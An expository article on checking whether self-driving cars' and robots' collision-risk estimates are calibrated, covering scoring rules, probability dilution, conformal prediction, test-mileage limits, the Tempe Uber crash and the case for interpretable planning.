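The basic check is a reliability table, which groups forecasts by their predicted probability and counts how often the event happened in each group. This table uses made-up data for 1,300 forecasts that an oncoming driver will continue straight.

| Predicted chance of continuing | Forecasts | Drivers expected to continue | Drivers who continued | Observed frequency |
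|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 3% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 22 | 11% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 38 | 38% |

The most serious error is in the 1% row, where three times as many drivers continued as forecast, because a cautious planner turns when the forecast is in the lowest rows. The totals don't show this problem. They are close, with 80 drivers expected to continue and 90 who did. The error in the 50% row is larger in percentage points but harmless, because the car would wait at either 50% or 38%.

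The Brier score condenses such a table into one number, the average squared difference between each forecast p and the outcome c, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-c_i)^2$$

These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.057 (lower is better). Forecasting the overall average of 6.9% for all 1,300 drivers would be perfectly calibrated but would not help in deciding when to turn. It would score 0.064, because the Brier score also depends on how well the forecasts distinguish between drivers.

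The Brier score barely registers errors in small probabilities, however. Correcting the first row from 1% to 3% improves it only from 0.0570 to 0.0567. The log loss is more sensitive:

$$\text{Log loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[c_i\ln p_i+(1-c_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

The same correction lowers the log score by about 5%, from 0.220 to 0.210. An event that occurs adds 2.3 to the sum if the forecast gave it a 10% probability, and 9.2 if the forecast gave it 0.01%. If the forecast gave it zero probability, the whole score becomes infinite.

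### A robot among pedestrians

Statisticians use these scores routinely, but few researchers have applied them to a planner while it drives. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) does so with a simulated robot that travels 36 meters along a corridor full of pedestrians. Twenty times a second, the planner compares 400 possible movements over the next two seconds. Its collision probabilities account for uncertainty about where the robot is and where the pedestrians will go.

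The researchers deliberately made each uncertainty too small or too large. They then compared the calculated risk for the next time step with what happened, counting a contact whenever the robot's center came within 0.8 meters of a pedestrian's. The table gives the results for the densest of three scenes.

| Forecast uncertainty | Location uncertainty | Robot reached its goal | Average predicted risk | Time steps in contact | Brier score | Log loss |
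|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 87.7% | 0.09% | 4.8% | 0.047 | 1.04 |
| Too small | Too large | 47.3% | 0.04% | 5.3% | 0.053 | 1.16 |
| Too large | Too small | 95.4% | 1.59% | 4.1% | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Too large | Too large | 67.3% | 0.76% | 4.8% | 0.045 | 0.20 |

When the forecasts were too confident, the planner estimated almost no risk and the log loss rose above 1. The Brier score changed much less, as in the invented example. The success rate was highest when the forecast uncertainty was too large and the location uncertainty was too small, but the robot then took about 57 seconds per trip, compared with 47 in the other three cases.

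In the last row, with greater uncertainty about both the robot's position and the pedestrians' movements, the robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 m/s, its success rate fell from 95.4% to 67.3%, and the predicted risk halved. This is surprising because greater uncertainty might be expected to make the robot drive more carefully.

Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. The forecast spreads a total probability of 100% over all the places a pedestrian might be. As the spread grows, the probability at any one spot eventually shrinks, including the spot the robot is about to cross, so the path looks safe.

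### Satellites that look safer when tracked badly

Satellite operators met this problem first. When two objects in orbit are about to pass close together, the operator calculates the probability of a collision from tracking data and decides whether to move the satellite. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains why worse tracking can lower the calculated probability.

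In one of their examples, the best estimate is that two objects will miss each other by five times their combined radius. The second column of the table gives the result of their formula for different levels of tracking error, and the third gives a measure from a later paper, discussed below.

| Tracking error (standard deviation, in combined radii) | Calculated collision probability | Confidence that a collision is coming (Lee and Lee) |
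|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 3.5 | 1.5% | 38% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 97% |
| 160 | 0.002% | nearly 100% |

At first, a larger error raises the calculated probability of a collision, because the objects might be closer than they seem. Beyond a certain point, more error lowers it, because the collision zone becomes a tiny part of the region where the objects might be. If the error is ten times the combined radius, the operator will calculate at least a 99.5% chance of a miss, even for two objects heading straight at each other.

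Even a low alarm threshold misses collisions when the error is large. NASA analysts treat a calculated probability above 0.044% as high risk. That threshold detects about 91% of impending head-on collisions when the error is ten combined radii, 65% when it is 20, and none when it is above 34.

Balch and colleagues accept the arithmetic but distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. If a faulty thruster pushes a satellite in a random direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely, so the falling probability is correct. But if the satellite's path is fixed and only the measurements are poor, worse data can lower the calculated probability without changing the path. Similarly, a child who may run in any direction is less likely to reach a particular spot on the street than a child walking straight toward it, but fog on a car's camera lens doesn't change where the child is.

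A diluted probability can still be calibrated. Suppose that, because of poor tracking, a system calculates a 0.1% risk for each of 1,000 encounters, and one ends in a collision. The predicted and actual rates would match perfectly in the reliability table, but the operator would have had no warning of that collision. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the system recognizes real dangers as well as whether its percentages are right on average.

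Their remedy is to draw an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position and move the satellite whenever the two ellipsoids come too close. If each ellipsoid extends four standard deviations from its center in every direction, it contains the object 99.9% of the time, and collisions occur in at most 0.227% of encounters. Worse data make the ellipsoids larger, which can only lead to more maneuvers. This guarantee assumes that the tracking errors are normally distributed and unbiased.

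Lee and Lee (2025), in *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution*, still use a single number, but theirs is the probability that the operator would measure a miss distance at least as large as the one observed if the objects were just touching. As the table shows, this number rises steadily as the data get worse.

Both remedies have drawbacks for a self-driving car. A car that treated every poorly seen pedestrian as a likely collision would stop constantly, whereas a satellite operator warned days ahead can collect more data before deciding.

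### Was it dilution?

Dilution is a mathematical fact, but the robot experiment doesn't show that it caused the failures. Serfling and colleagues attribute them to inflating two uncertainties together. But success fell most, from 87.7% to 47.3%, when the forecasts were overconfident and only the location uncertainty was inflated. Inflating location uncertainty might dilute the risk by itself, but then the combination would not be the cause.

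The contact figures suggest that the robot may also have failed because its position estimate got worse and it lost its way in the corridor, which had no landmarks. Inflating the location uncertainty cut the success rate, meaning the share of runs that reached the goal area, by 28 or 40 percentage points, but raised the share of time in contact by less than one point. The researchers averaged their other measures over successful runs only, so the figures don't show how the failed runs ended. To inflate the uncertainty, they changed the noise settings of the program that works out the robot's position, which can change the position estimate itself as well as its stated uncertainty.

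The predicted risks were also too low in all four cases, by a factor of about 2.6 at best and more than 100 at worst. This may be partly because the planner and the test define a collision differently. The planner counts a collision when a pedestrian's center falls inside a square with sides of 0.8 meters, while the test counts a contact anywhere inside a circle with a radius of 0.8 meters. The circle's area is about three times as large, enough to explain the whole gap in the best case. The paper's formulas are also inconsistent about the limit on risk, which is 5% in one and 95% in another.

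The experiment gives good reason to doubt the common engineering habit of widening every uncertainty a little to be safe. It also suggests a simple way to test a car, which is to blur its sensor data and see whether it speeds up.

### Paths with a calculated risk of zero

*CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) gives a second set of calibration figures, for a system that checks a learned driver's candidate paths against forecasts of other road users. The team tested the system's predictions on 5,962 moments of simulated driving in two towns not used for training. At each moment, they drew 15 constant-speed paths, calculated the risk of each over four seconds, and checked whether a car following it would have hit anyone in the recording.

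| Predicted risk | Observed frequency of a collision |
|---|---|
| 0, with the car's own detections only | 7.1% |
| 0, with roadside detections added | 2.9% |
| 0, with all sources, including other vehicles | 2.4% |
| 35% (own and roadside detections) | 24% |
| 65% (own and roadside detections) | 46% |
| 75% (own and roadside detections) | 57% |

The system overestimates risk in the middle of the range, so the car loses some time, but it underestimates risk when it calculates a value of zero. A stricter bound can't correct this, because a path with a calculated risk of zero passes any limit. Even with roadside detections, the car hits someone on these paths 29 times as often as a 0.1% bound would allow.

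A summary score such as the expected calibration error would have hidden the difference between the two sets of forecasts. This score is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. It was 0.074 with the car's own detections and 0.073 with roadside detections, although the forecasts using roadside detections rated far fewer actual collisions impossible.

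Most of the remaining misses seem to come from perception, and better forecasting cannot account for a pedestrian the sensors didn't detect. When Li and colleagues replaced the forecasts with the true future movements of every detected road user, 1.8% of the zero-risk paths still hit someone.

The 2.9% is not a crash rate for the car, because the test paths continue at constant speed, while a real car would replan and brake, and the recorded road users don't react. But the test also leaves out the planner's selection of paths, which could make the real figures worse. Suppose 1,000 possible turns each have a true risk of 0.2%, and the software estimates the risk at 0.1% for 500 of them and 0.4% for the other 500. With a bound of 0.1%, the car makes the 500 turns rated at 0.1% and rejects the rest. Every turn it makes carries twice the permitted risk, although the software overestimated the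 risk on average across all 1,000. A planner tends to select paths whose risk it has underestimated, so the reliability table has to cover the plans the car carries out.

CoSel's limit, or "risk budget", is 0.3, which corresponds to an observed risk of about 20% on the test paths. The car makes a new decision every fifth of a second, and each decision covers the next four seconds. An hour contains 900 separate four-second periods, so a car that took a 20% risk in each would have 180 collisions an hour. If one collision in 1,000 is fatal, the EU's indicative figure allows about one collision in nine million such periods.

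The researchers chose the risk budget of 0.3 by replaying 53 scenarios with different budgets. A budget of 0.1 flagged all 11 collisions, typically 5.9 seconds ahead, but also raised flags in 11.4% of time steps in scenes without conflict. A budget of 0.3 flagged nine of the 11, typically 2.3 seconds ahead, and cut the unnecessary flags to 5.4%. The budget is a sensitivity setting, and the researchers don't present 0.3 as an acceptable risk to the public, so a regulator who read it literally as "at most 30% risk" would misunderstand it.

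### Limits on events common enough to count

A planner's limit is much easier to check if it applies to something that happens often. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernhard, 2022), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, limits the share of time a car spends violating its "safety envelope", the distance it would need to avoid a collision no matter what others on the road did. Human drivers do this regularly. In a study the thesis cites, they kept less than the safe distance for 4% to 8% of the driving time where a lane ended and they had to merge.

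Bernhard simulated merging onto a freeway and turning left with risk limits from 1% to 100%, and compared each limit with the share of time the car spent in violation. When merging, the average share matched the limit up to 20%. At the left turn, it matched up to 40% for a version of the planner that knew exactly how the other drivers would behave. Above those levels, violations stopped increasing because driving closer to other cars no longer saved time. With an ordinary planner that treated violations as a penalty, there was no clear relation between the penalty setting and the time spent in violation.

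Policymakers need this comparison between the risk limit someone set and the risk that resulted. It also shows that a limit on average risk allows some individual drives to exceed the limit, as happened even when the average met it.

Staying within the envelope limit is not the same as staying within a collision limit, however. Bernhard's planner had no collisions in either scenario with a limit of 10%, but some from 20% upward. To connect the two quantities, he proposes multiplying:

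$$\Pr(\text{collision})=\beta\cdot\Pr(\text{collision}\mid\text{violation})$$

β is the limit on violations. If β is 10% and one violation in 1,000 leads to a collision, the limit on collision risk is 0.01%. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration. He leaves measuring the actual rate to future work, which would need many recorded and simulated scenes for each type of maneuver.

That factor may not carry over from people to software. A human who follows too closely is often watching the driver ahead for signs of braking. A planner that uses up its risk allowance wherever this saves the most time may violate the envelope in more dangerous ways. The factor therefore has to be estimated from the planner's own driving.

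Comparing a risk limit with a calculated risk is a weaker test than comparing it with what actually happens. Mustafa and colleagues found that their robot planner stayed well below its risk limit, but they relied on the planner's own forecasts, which could be wrong.

### Conformal prediction

If the stated uncertainties are unreliable, an engineer can use the forecasts' past errors instead. Conformal prediction does this, with a guarantee that holds whatever model produced the forecasts. Serfling and colleagues plan to add it to their robot.

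Suppose a car has made 999 forecasts of where an oncoming car would be in two seconds, and the engineer has measured how far off each one was. To cover 99% of cases, the engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 990th. If that error is 3.1 meters, the planner draws a circle with a 3.1-meter radius around its next forecast and keeps out of it. In general, with n past errors, the radius q is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

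$$\Pr(\text{next error}\le q)\ge 1-\alpha$$

A plan that avoids the circle then has at most a 1% chance of hitting that car at that moment. As with the satellite ellipsoids, greater uncertainty makes the circle larger, so dilution cannot make a path look safer. The planner still has to divide its risk budget among road users and moments.

Guaranteeing a very small risk takes a lot of data. With errors from 999 past forecasts, the strictest possible guarantee is 99.9%, and the radius is then the largest of those errors. For the 0.0002% bound that the EU's figure implied for a contested left turn, the engineer would need 499,999 past forecasts.

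The guarantee also assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. Traffic breaks this assumption in several ways. Errors recorded in dry Phoenix may be smaller than those in a Boston snowstorm. A thousand forecasts from one drive mostly concern the same few drivers, so they don't count as a thousand separate cases. And if smaller circles make the car drive more assertively, other drivers may react differently from those in the data.

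Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. Suppose 2% of road users are cyclists, and the circles contain 60% of the cyclists' positions and 99.8% of everyone else's. Overall, the circles still contain 99% of positions. Engineers can reduce this problem by calculating a separate radius for each type of road user, if they have enough data on each. Some versions of the method widen the circle after every miss and shrink it again while forecasts are good. These versions can keep the long-run share of misses near a target even when conditions change, but they widen the circle only after a miss has occurred.

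### What test driving can and cannot confirm

Checking the risk by letting the cars drive and counting crashes would take a very long time. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that demonstrating the rate of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

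The 3/n rule gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to confirm each standard at 95% confidence. The last column is calculated for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, and the EU figure is based on an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour.

| Standard | Miles per death | Miles needed without a death | Time for 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US average | 74 million | 222 million | 4.4 years |
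| EU footnote | 300 million | 900 million | 18 years |
| A hundred times as safe as the US average | 7.4 billion | 22 billion | 440 years |

One death, even if the car did not cause it, raises each requirement by more than half.

Robotaxis have now driven far more than the 10 million miles that Paddock mentioned. Waymo alone had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. That is enough to compare its rate of common crashes with that of human drivers, but not its rate of deaths. Average American drivers would be expected to cause about 1.7 deaths over that distance, so they would have about an 18% chance of causing none. Waymo also drove those miles with several versions of its software, and an old version's record is only indirect evidence about the current one.

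Kalra and Paddock treat miles driven as the only evidence of safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that anyone building a car takes many precautions first, and that the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. Suppose a car either meets the EU figure or has a hidden flaw that makes it ten times as deadly. After 30 million miles without a death, an assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the car met the figure would be about 96% sure, and one who was 50% sure would be 71% sure. The researcher acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the earlier confidence.

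A fleet needs far fewer miles to test the forecasts behind the risk calculation than to measure its death rate. If a fleet makes five contested left turns an hour at 30 miles per hour, it makes about 167,000 of them in a million miles. If the planner gives the oncoming driver a 0.2% chance of continuing at each turn, about 330 drivers should do so, and engineers can check that number to within about 11%. They need to interpret the count carefully, because some drivers will brake only because the car has started to turn. They can separately test the probability of a collision if the driver does continue, using simulation and test tracks.

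### A checklist for an assessor

An assessor who has to decide whether a car's risk bound means what it says could ask the manufacturer for the following:

- **Executed plans.** A reliability table for the plans the car carried out, with the number of cases in each row and a separate row for a calculated risk of zero. About ten observed events in a row fix its true rate to within roughly a factor of two, so a row at 0.1% needs some 10,000 plans.
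- **Definitions.** Proof that the planner and the test use the same outlines, the same time period and the same meaning of "collision".
- **Breakdowns.** Separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, for night and bad weather, and for at least one city that supplied no training data.
- **Degraded sensors.** A test in which engineers blur or delay the sensor data. The car should not speed up, and its calculated risk should not fall without a good reason.
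- **Missed road users.** The share of real dangers that no sensor reported, measured with independent equipment such as roadside cameras.
- **Substitute measures.** If the limit applies to close calls or envelope violations, evidence from this planner's own driving of how often they lead to collisions.
- **Guarantees.** For any statistical guarantee, the number of separate drives behind it and the conditions under which the engineers recorded them.
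- **Rare events.** A statement of which part of the safety claim rests on miles driven and which on earlier evidence, with the calculation that combines them.
- **Updates.** A record of the calculated risk of every executed plan, and a rule for which of these tests the manufacturer repeats after a software change or a move to a new city.

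## Judging the argument for white-box decision making

A manufacturer can fill in a reliability table only if its car calculates a risk for each plan, which not every design does. Khonji and colleagues want such a calculation in every car, and call their white-box approach "crucial for future adoption of AVs on a large scale" without arguing the point at length. The rest of their paper suggests an argument built from the first three of these claims, and it also needs the fourth:

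1. A policymaker's limit on risk has no effect unless something in the car calculates a risk.
2. Investigators can find the cause of a crash if they can inspect the car's subsystems separately.
3. People will accept self-driving cars whose reasoning they can follow.
4. Readable software need not drive worse than unreadable software. If it did, its benefits would have to outweigh extra crashes.

### A limit needs a number

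A 0.1% limit on collision risk can't be applied to a neural network that turns camera images directly into a path, because nobody can identify a quantity inside it that represents the probability of a collision. A regulator could instead limit crashes per million miles, which requires no access to the software. But that limit can be enforced only after crashes have happened, and checking a limit on deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Limiting the risk of individual maneuvers in advance requires calculating that risk.

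If a black box drives the car, a separate program can calculate the collision risk by comparing the proposed path with forecasts of other road users, and block the path if the risk is too high. Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, recommend tools of this kind to regulators, including "safety filters" for robots controlled by neural networks. They also point to statistical guarantees that can support a safety certificate without a description of the whole model, so a company could keep its design secret.

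Many ordinary cars already have a simple outside check, automatic emergency braking, which works without any information about why the driver is heading toward a pedestrian.

An outside check can reject a plan, but it is less useful for finding a better one. In the earlier left-turn example, the best permitted plan was to wait one step and turn only if the next measurement suggested slowing. A planner with the limit built into its search finds that plan. A check that is given only the proposed turn can stop the car, but the black box may then propose the same turn again. Khonji and colleagues also want the car to identify which constraint is causing the problem and offer the passenger a different goal, such as a later arrival. That requires access to the planner's goals and alternatives.

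A policymaker's limit therefore justifies a readable risk calculation, but not necessarily a readable driver.

### What investigators learned from the Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's records. The software detected an object, classified it, predicted its path from its class and earlier positions, and then adjusted the car's own path. The table shows these stages up to the impact.

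| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None; traveling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane | Planned to slow for an upcoming right turn |
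| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognized an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The human operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

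Three design rules explain most of the table. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

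The last rule concerned emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. To avoid violent stops for false alarms, the car suppressed braking for the first second of an emergency, without alerting the operator. After that, it braked hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely. By a rough calculation that ignores the time the brakes take to reach full force, braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the car detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph.

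Because investigators could identify each fault separately, Uber could repair them one by one. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and to brake in an emergency even if braking can only soften the impact. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it.

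Investigators could also replay sensor data through an end-to-end network and edit the images, for example by removing the bicycle, to see whether the path changed. That might reveal when the network fails, but they would not find a line of code that discards an object's history. Engineers would usually repair the network by retraining it, then test all of its driving again.

Investigators could explain only part of the crash from the software records, however. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. Uber had stopped using a second operator about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars. Investigators learned this from a camera, phone records and interviews,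 which they would have needed whatever kind of software the car used.

The crash is also evidence against relying on readability for safety, because someone still has to look for a readable fault and have the authority to fix it. Uber's engineers could have found the rule about discarded history before anyone died. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally saw people crossing between intersections, and their training covered such crossings. But the company had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

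The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A separate braking system might therefore have saved her even though Uber's driving system, which was inspectable, failed.

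A risk-bounded planner might have done better than Uber's software, but only if its forecast allowed for pedestrians crossing at that spot. Suppose that four seconds before the impact, perception had given a 10% probability that the object was a pedestrian, and the forecast had given such a pedestrian a 50% chance of walking into the car's path. Keeping the same speed would have carried a 5% collision risk, fifty times a 0.1% bound, so the car would have slowed. If the forecast had assumed that pedestrians never cross there, the calculated risk would have been zero and the car would have kept its speed under any bound.

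### Do explanations make people trust the car?

Khonji and colleagues expect the public to demand transparency as self-driving cars spread. Researchers have tested a related idea by having simulated cars explain their actions to passengers.

*Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) reports on 32 people who each took four rides in a driving simulator at the University of Michigan. During each ride, the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lanes because of a stopped truck. Depending on the ride, it gave no explanation, explained its action seven seconds beforehand, explained it just afterward, or asked for permission.

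People trusted the car most when it explained its actions before taking them. But when the researchers averaged the ratings for explanations given before and after the action, trust was not significantly different from trust in the car that explained nothing. Anxiety and mental workload didn't differ significantly among the four rides either. With only 32 people, the experiment could have missed small effects, but it doesn't support the idea that any explanation is better than none.

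The content of an explanation matters as well as its timing. In its review of earlier work, *When2Talk* (2026) reports that explaining why a car acts can improve trust and understanding more than describing the action alone. Passengers' responses also vary with their culture, the danger of the situation and whether the explanation is correct.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, measured how much the correctness of a car's explanations matters. They showed 232 people short videos of a simulated car that always drove safely and lawfully. Each person saw the same drives with three kinds of explanation. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the explanation could give the correct reason, wrongly cite a cyclist, or state that the car was merging right because of a cyclist. Ratings in the table are out of 10, except for the percentages.

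| Measure | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the car's driving, even though the driving was identical in all three versions of the experiment. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the wrong explanation described an action that would have caused a crash. But no version left out explanations altogether, so the experiment measures the harm from wrong explanations and not the benefit of correct ones. Even with correct explanations, people would have preferred to take control in nearly two-thirds of cases.

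A manufacturer could avoid such errors by making its explanations vaguer. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this in *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) with 39 people, who each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride the car used general words such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any mistakes in its perception. On the other two it named exactly what it had detected, and mistakes appeared in one of 22 explanations on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. The car avoided collisions and obeyed traffic rules on all three rides. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

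| Explanations | Feeling of safety | Anxiety | Urge to take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, few mistakes | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many mistakes | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The paper's abstract reports that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the difference (4.89 versus 4.93) is tiny and not statistically significant. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) also found that the level of detail had no significant effect on perceived safety or anxiety. It cites evidence that placebo explanations, which carry no real information, can have the same positive effects as real ones.

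People who felt anxious when the car made many mistakes may have been reasonable. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decisions. In Tempe, a car that named everything it detected would have announced a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in quick succession. A passenger would have been right to worry, but would have missed this warning sign if the car had said only "road user ahead".

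Displaying a probability carries a similar danger, because a car that overstated its confidence would probably gain trust in the same way as one whose confidence was justified. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) describes a test in which each car showed pedestrians how confident it was that it had detected them. High figures increased trust, while figures such as 20% made some people question the car's decisions. Twelve participants said that communicating uncertainty would make them trust a car more, and eight said it would make them trust it less.

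Passengers could rarely catch such an error. Participants in the video experiment could see that the supposed cyclist was a pedestrian, but passengers cannot tell a 0.1% risk from a 3% risk. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and others on "white box" explanations, in which non-experts tended to miss errors and believe the system when it was wrong.

These experiments measured feelings about simulated driving, not whether people would regularly use or buy a self-driving car. They also did not test readable planning. Kaufman and colleagues wrote their explanations to fit the videos. Omeiza and colleagues used a separate model that predicted the car's action and generated a sentence explaining its own prediction. If the prediction was wrong, the software used the simulator's record of the true situation instead, and the researchers then edited the results.

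Waymo's passengers have accepted driverless rides without following a risk calculation, which counts against the claim that white-box decisions are crucial for adoption. Those rides are still a small share of all driving, though, and public attitudes could change after a serious crash. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that giving a reason can help if it is correct and comes in time, but does harm if it is wrong.

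### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument that a readable model need not perform worse. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls the trade-off between readability and performance a myth, particularly for data that already come as meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests.

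Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offenses was about as accurate as COMPAS.

She also argues that readability can improve performance over time. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms on a fixed set of data changed the results by at most 1%. Understanding the results let the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which helped much more. Similarly, Uber's engineers learned what to change from the investigation after Tempe.

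One objection to white-box design is that a car starts with millions of pixels and laser points instead of a short list of facts. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She maintains that designers can still build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Her experience of high-stakes decisions comes from medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, so it provides little direct evidence about traffic.

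Planning and forecasting are closer to her examples, because perception has already reduced the scene to positions, speeds and lanes. The decision trees of Brewitt and colleagues are a fair test of her argument, and they came close to a neural network's accuracy, but they only predicted which exit a driver would take. No model that a person can read has yet matched the leading neural networks on full traffic scenes.

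Someone who cares mainly about results could also reply that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials show that they are effective. By the same reasoning, if a black-box car kills fewer people, insisting on a design people can understand would lead to more deaths. But a drug trial can often measure the outcome that matters within a few years. Measuring a car's death rate takes far longer, and the software usually changes in the meantime. Until the cars have driven enough miles, inspecting the design is one of the few ways to find a rare but deadly fault.

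One rule Rudin proposes for high-stakes decisions would ban a black box wherever an equally good interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a strict version, in which the company must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be deployed. This version would be hard to apply to driving, because a company can test the interpretable models it knows about but cannot prove that no other would do as well. Rudin warns that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

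Her milder proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform. A carmaker could run an interpretable planner and its own black-box system through the same simulated scenes and publish both sets of results. Regulators would then know how much performance, if any, they would give up by requiring interpretability.

### How much of the car a person can read

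Even the white-box design of Khonji and colleagues would contain black boxes. They name deep learning as a candidate for mapping obstacles and describe a neural network that forecasts drivers' paths. A person could read these networks' output to the planner but not see how they produced it. The Tempe records likewise include the change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact, but not what in the laser data caused it.

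The planner is easier to inspect, but the size of its search is a problem. In Alyassi and Khonji's highway test, looking seven decisions ahead produced nearly 50,000 situations. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once. Nobody could review a search that large while riding in the car, and an investigator would need weeks to read it.

An investigator seldom needs the planner's full record. Rudin points out that a large logical model can still give a short explanation for each decision. For the left turn, the record could be condensed to three numbers: a 0.39% chance that the oncoming car was continuing, a 90% chance of a collision if it was, and a limit of 0.1%. The first two multiply to 0.35%, which is above the limit, so the car waited. The planner based its decision on these numbers, and anyone can use them to work out what would have changed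 it.

An explanation produced afterward by a second model can sound the same but give the wrong reason. A program trained to imitate a black box might report that the car waited "because the oncoming car was close", when the black box had responded to something else in the image. Rudin argues that such explanations cannot be completely faithful, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the imitating program agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

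She gives an example from image recognition, where a common method highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the network. For one photograph of a dog, the highlighted areas looked essentially the same whether the method was used to explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The highlighting showed which parts of the picture influenced the network, but not how it used them.

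If the forecast is miscalibrated, the planner's three numbers still fully explain its decision but misstate the danger. Showing them to two decimal places may make them more convincing.

### What the law requires

The best-known legal duty to explain automated decisions is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Strawn and Sokol say it requires those who process personal data to give the rationale or criteria behind a fully automated decision. Rudin notes that it requires an explanation, not an interpretable model, and that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the software. A company could perhaps comply with an explanation like the one that looked nearly the same for "husky" and "flute".

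This duty may also cover few driving decisions. The relevant article covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person whose data the company processes. A decision to refuse someone a loan fits that description much better than a car's decision to turn left.

American guidance has been weaker. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* called for explanations suited to the level of risk, but it was not binding, as Strawn and Sokol point out. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that the federal vehicle-safety agency require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which had been voluntary.

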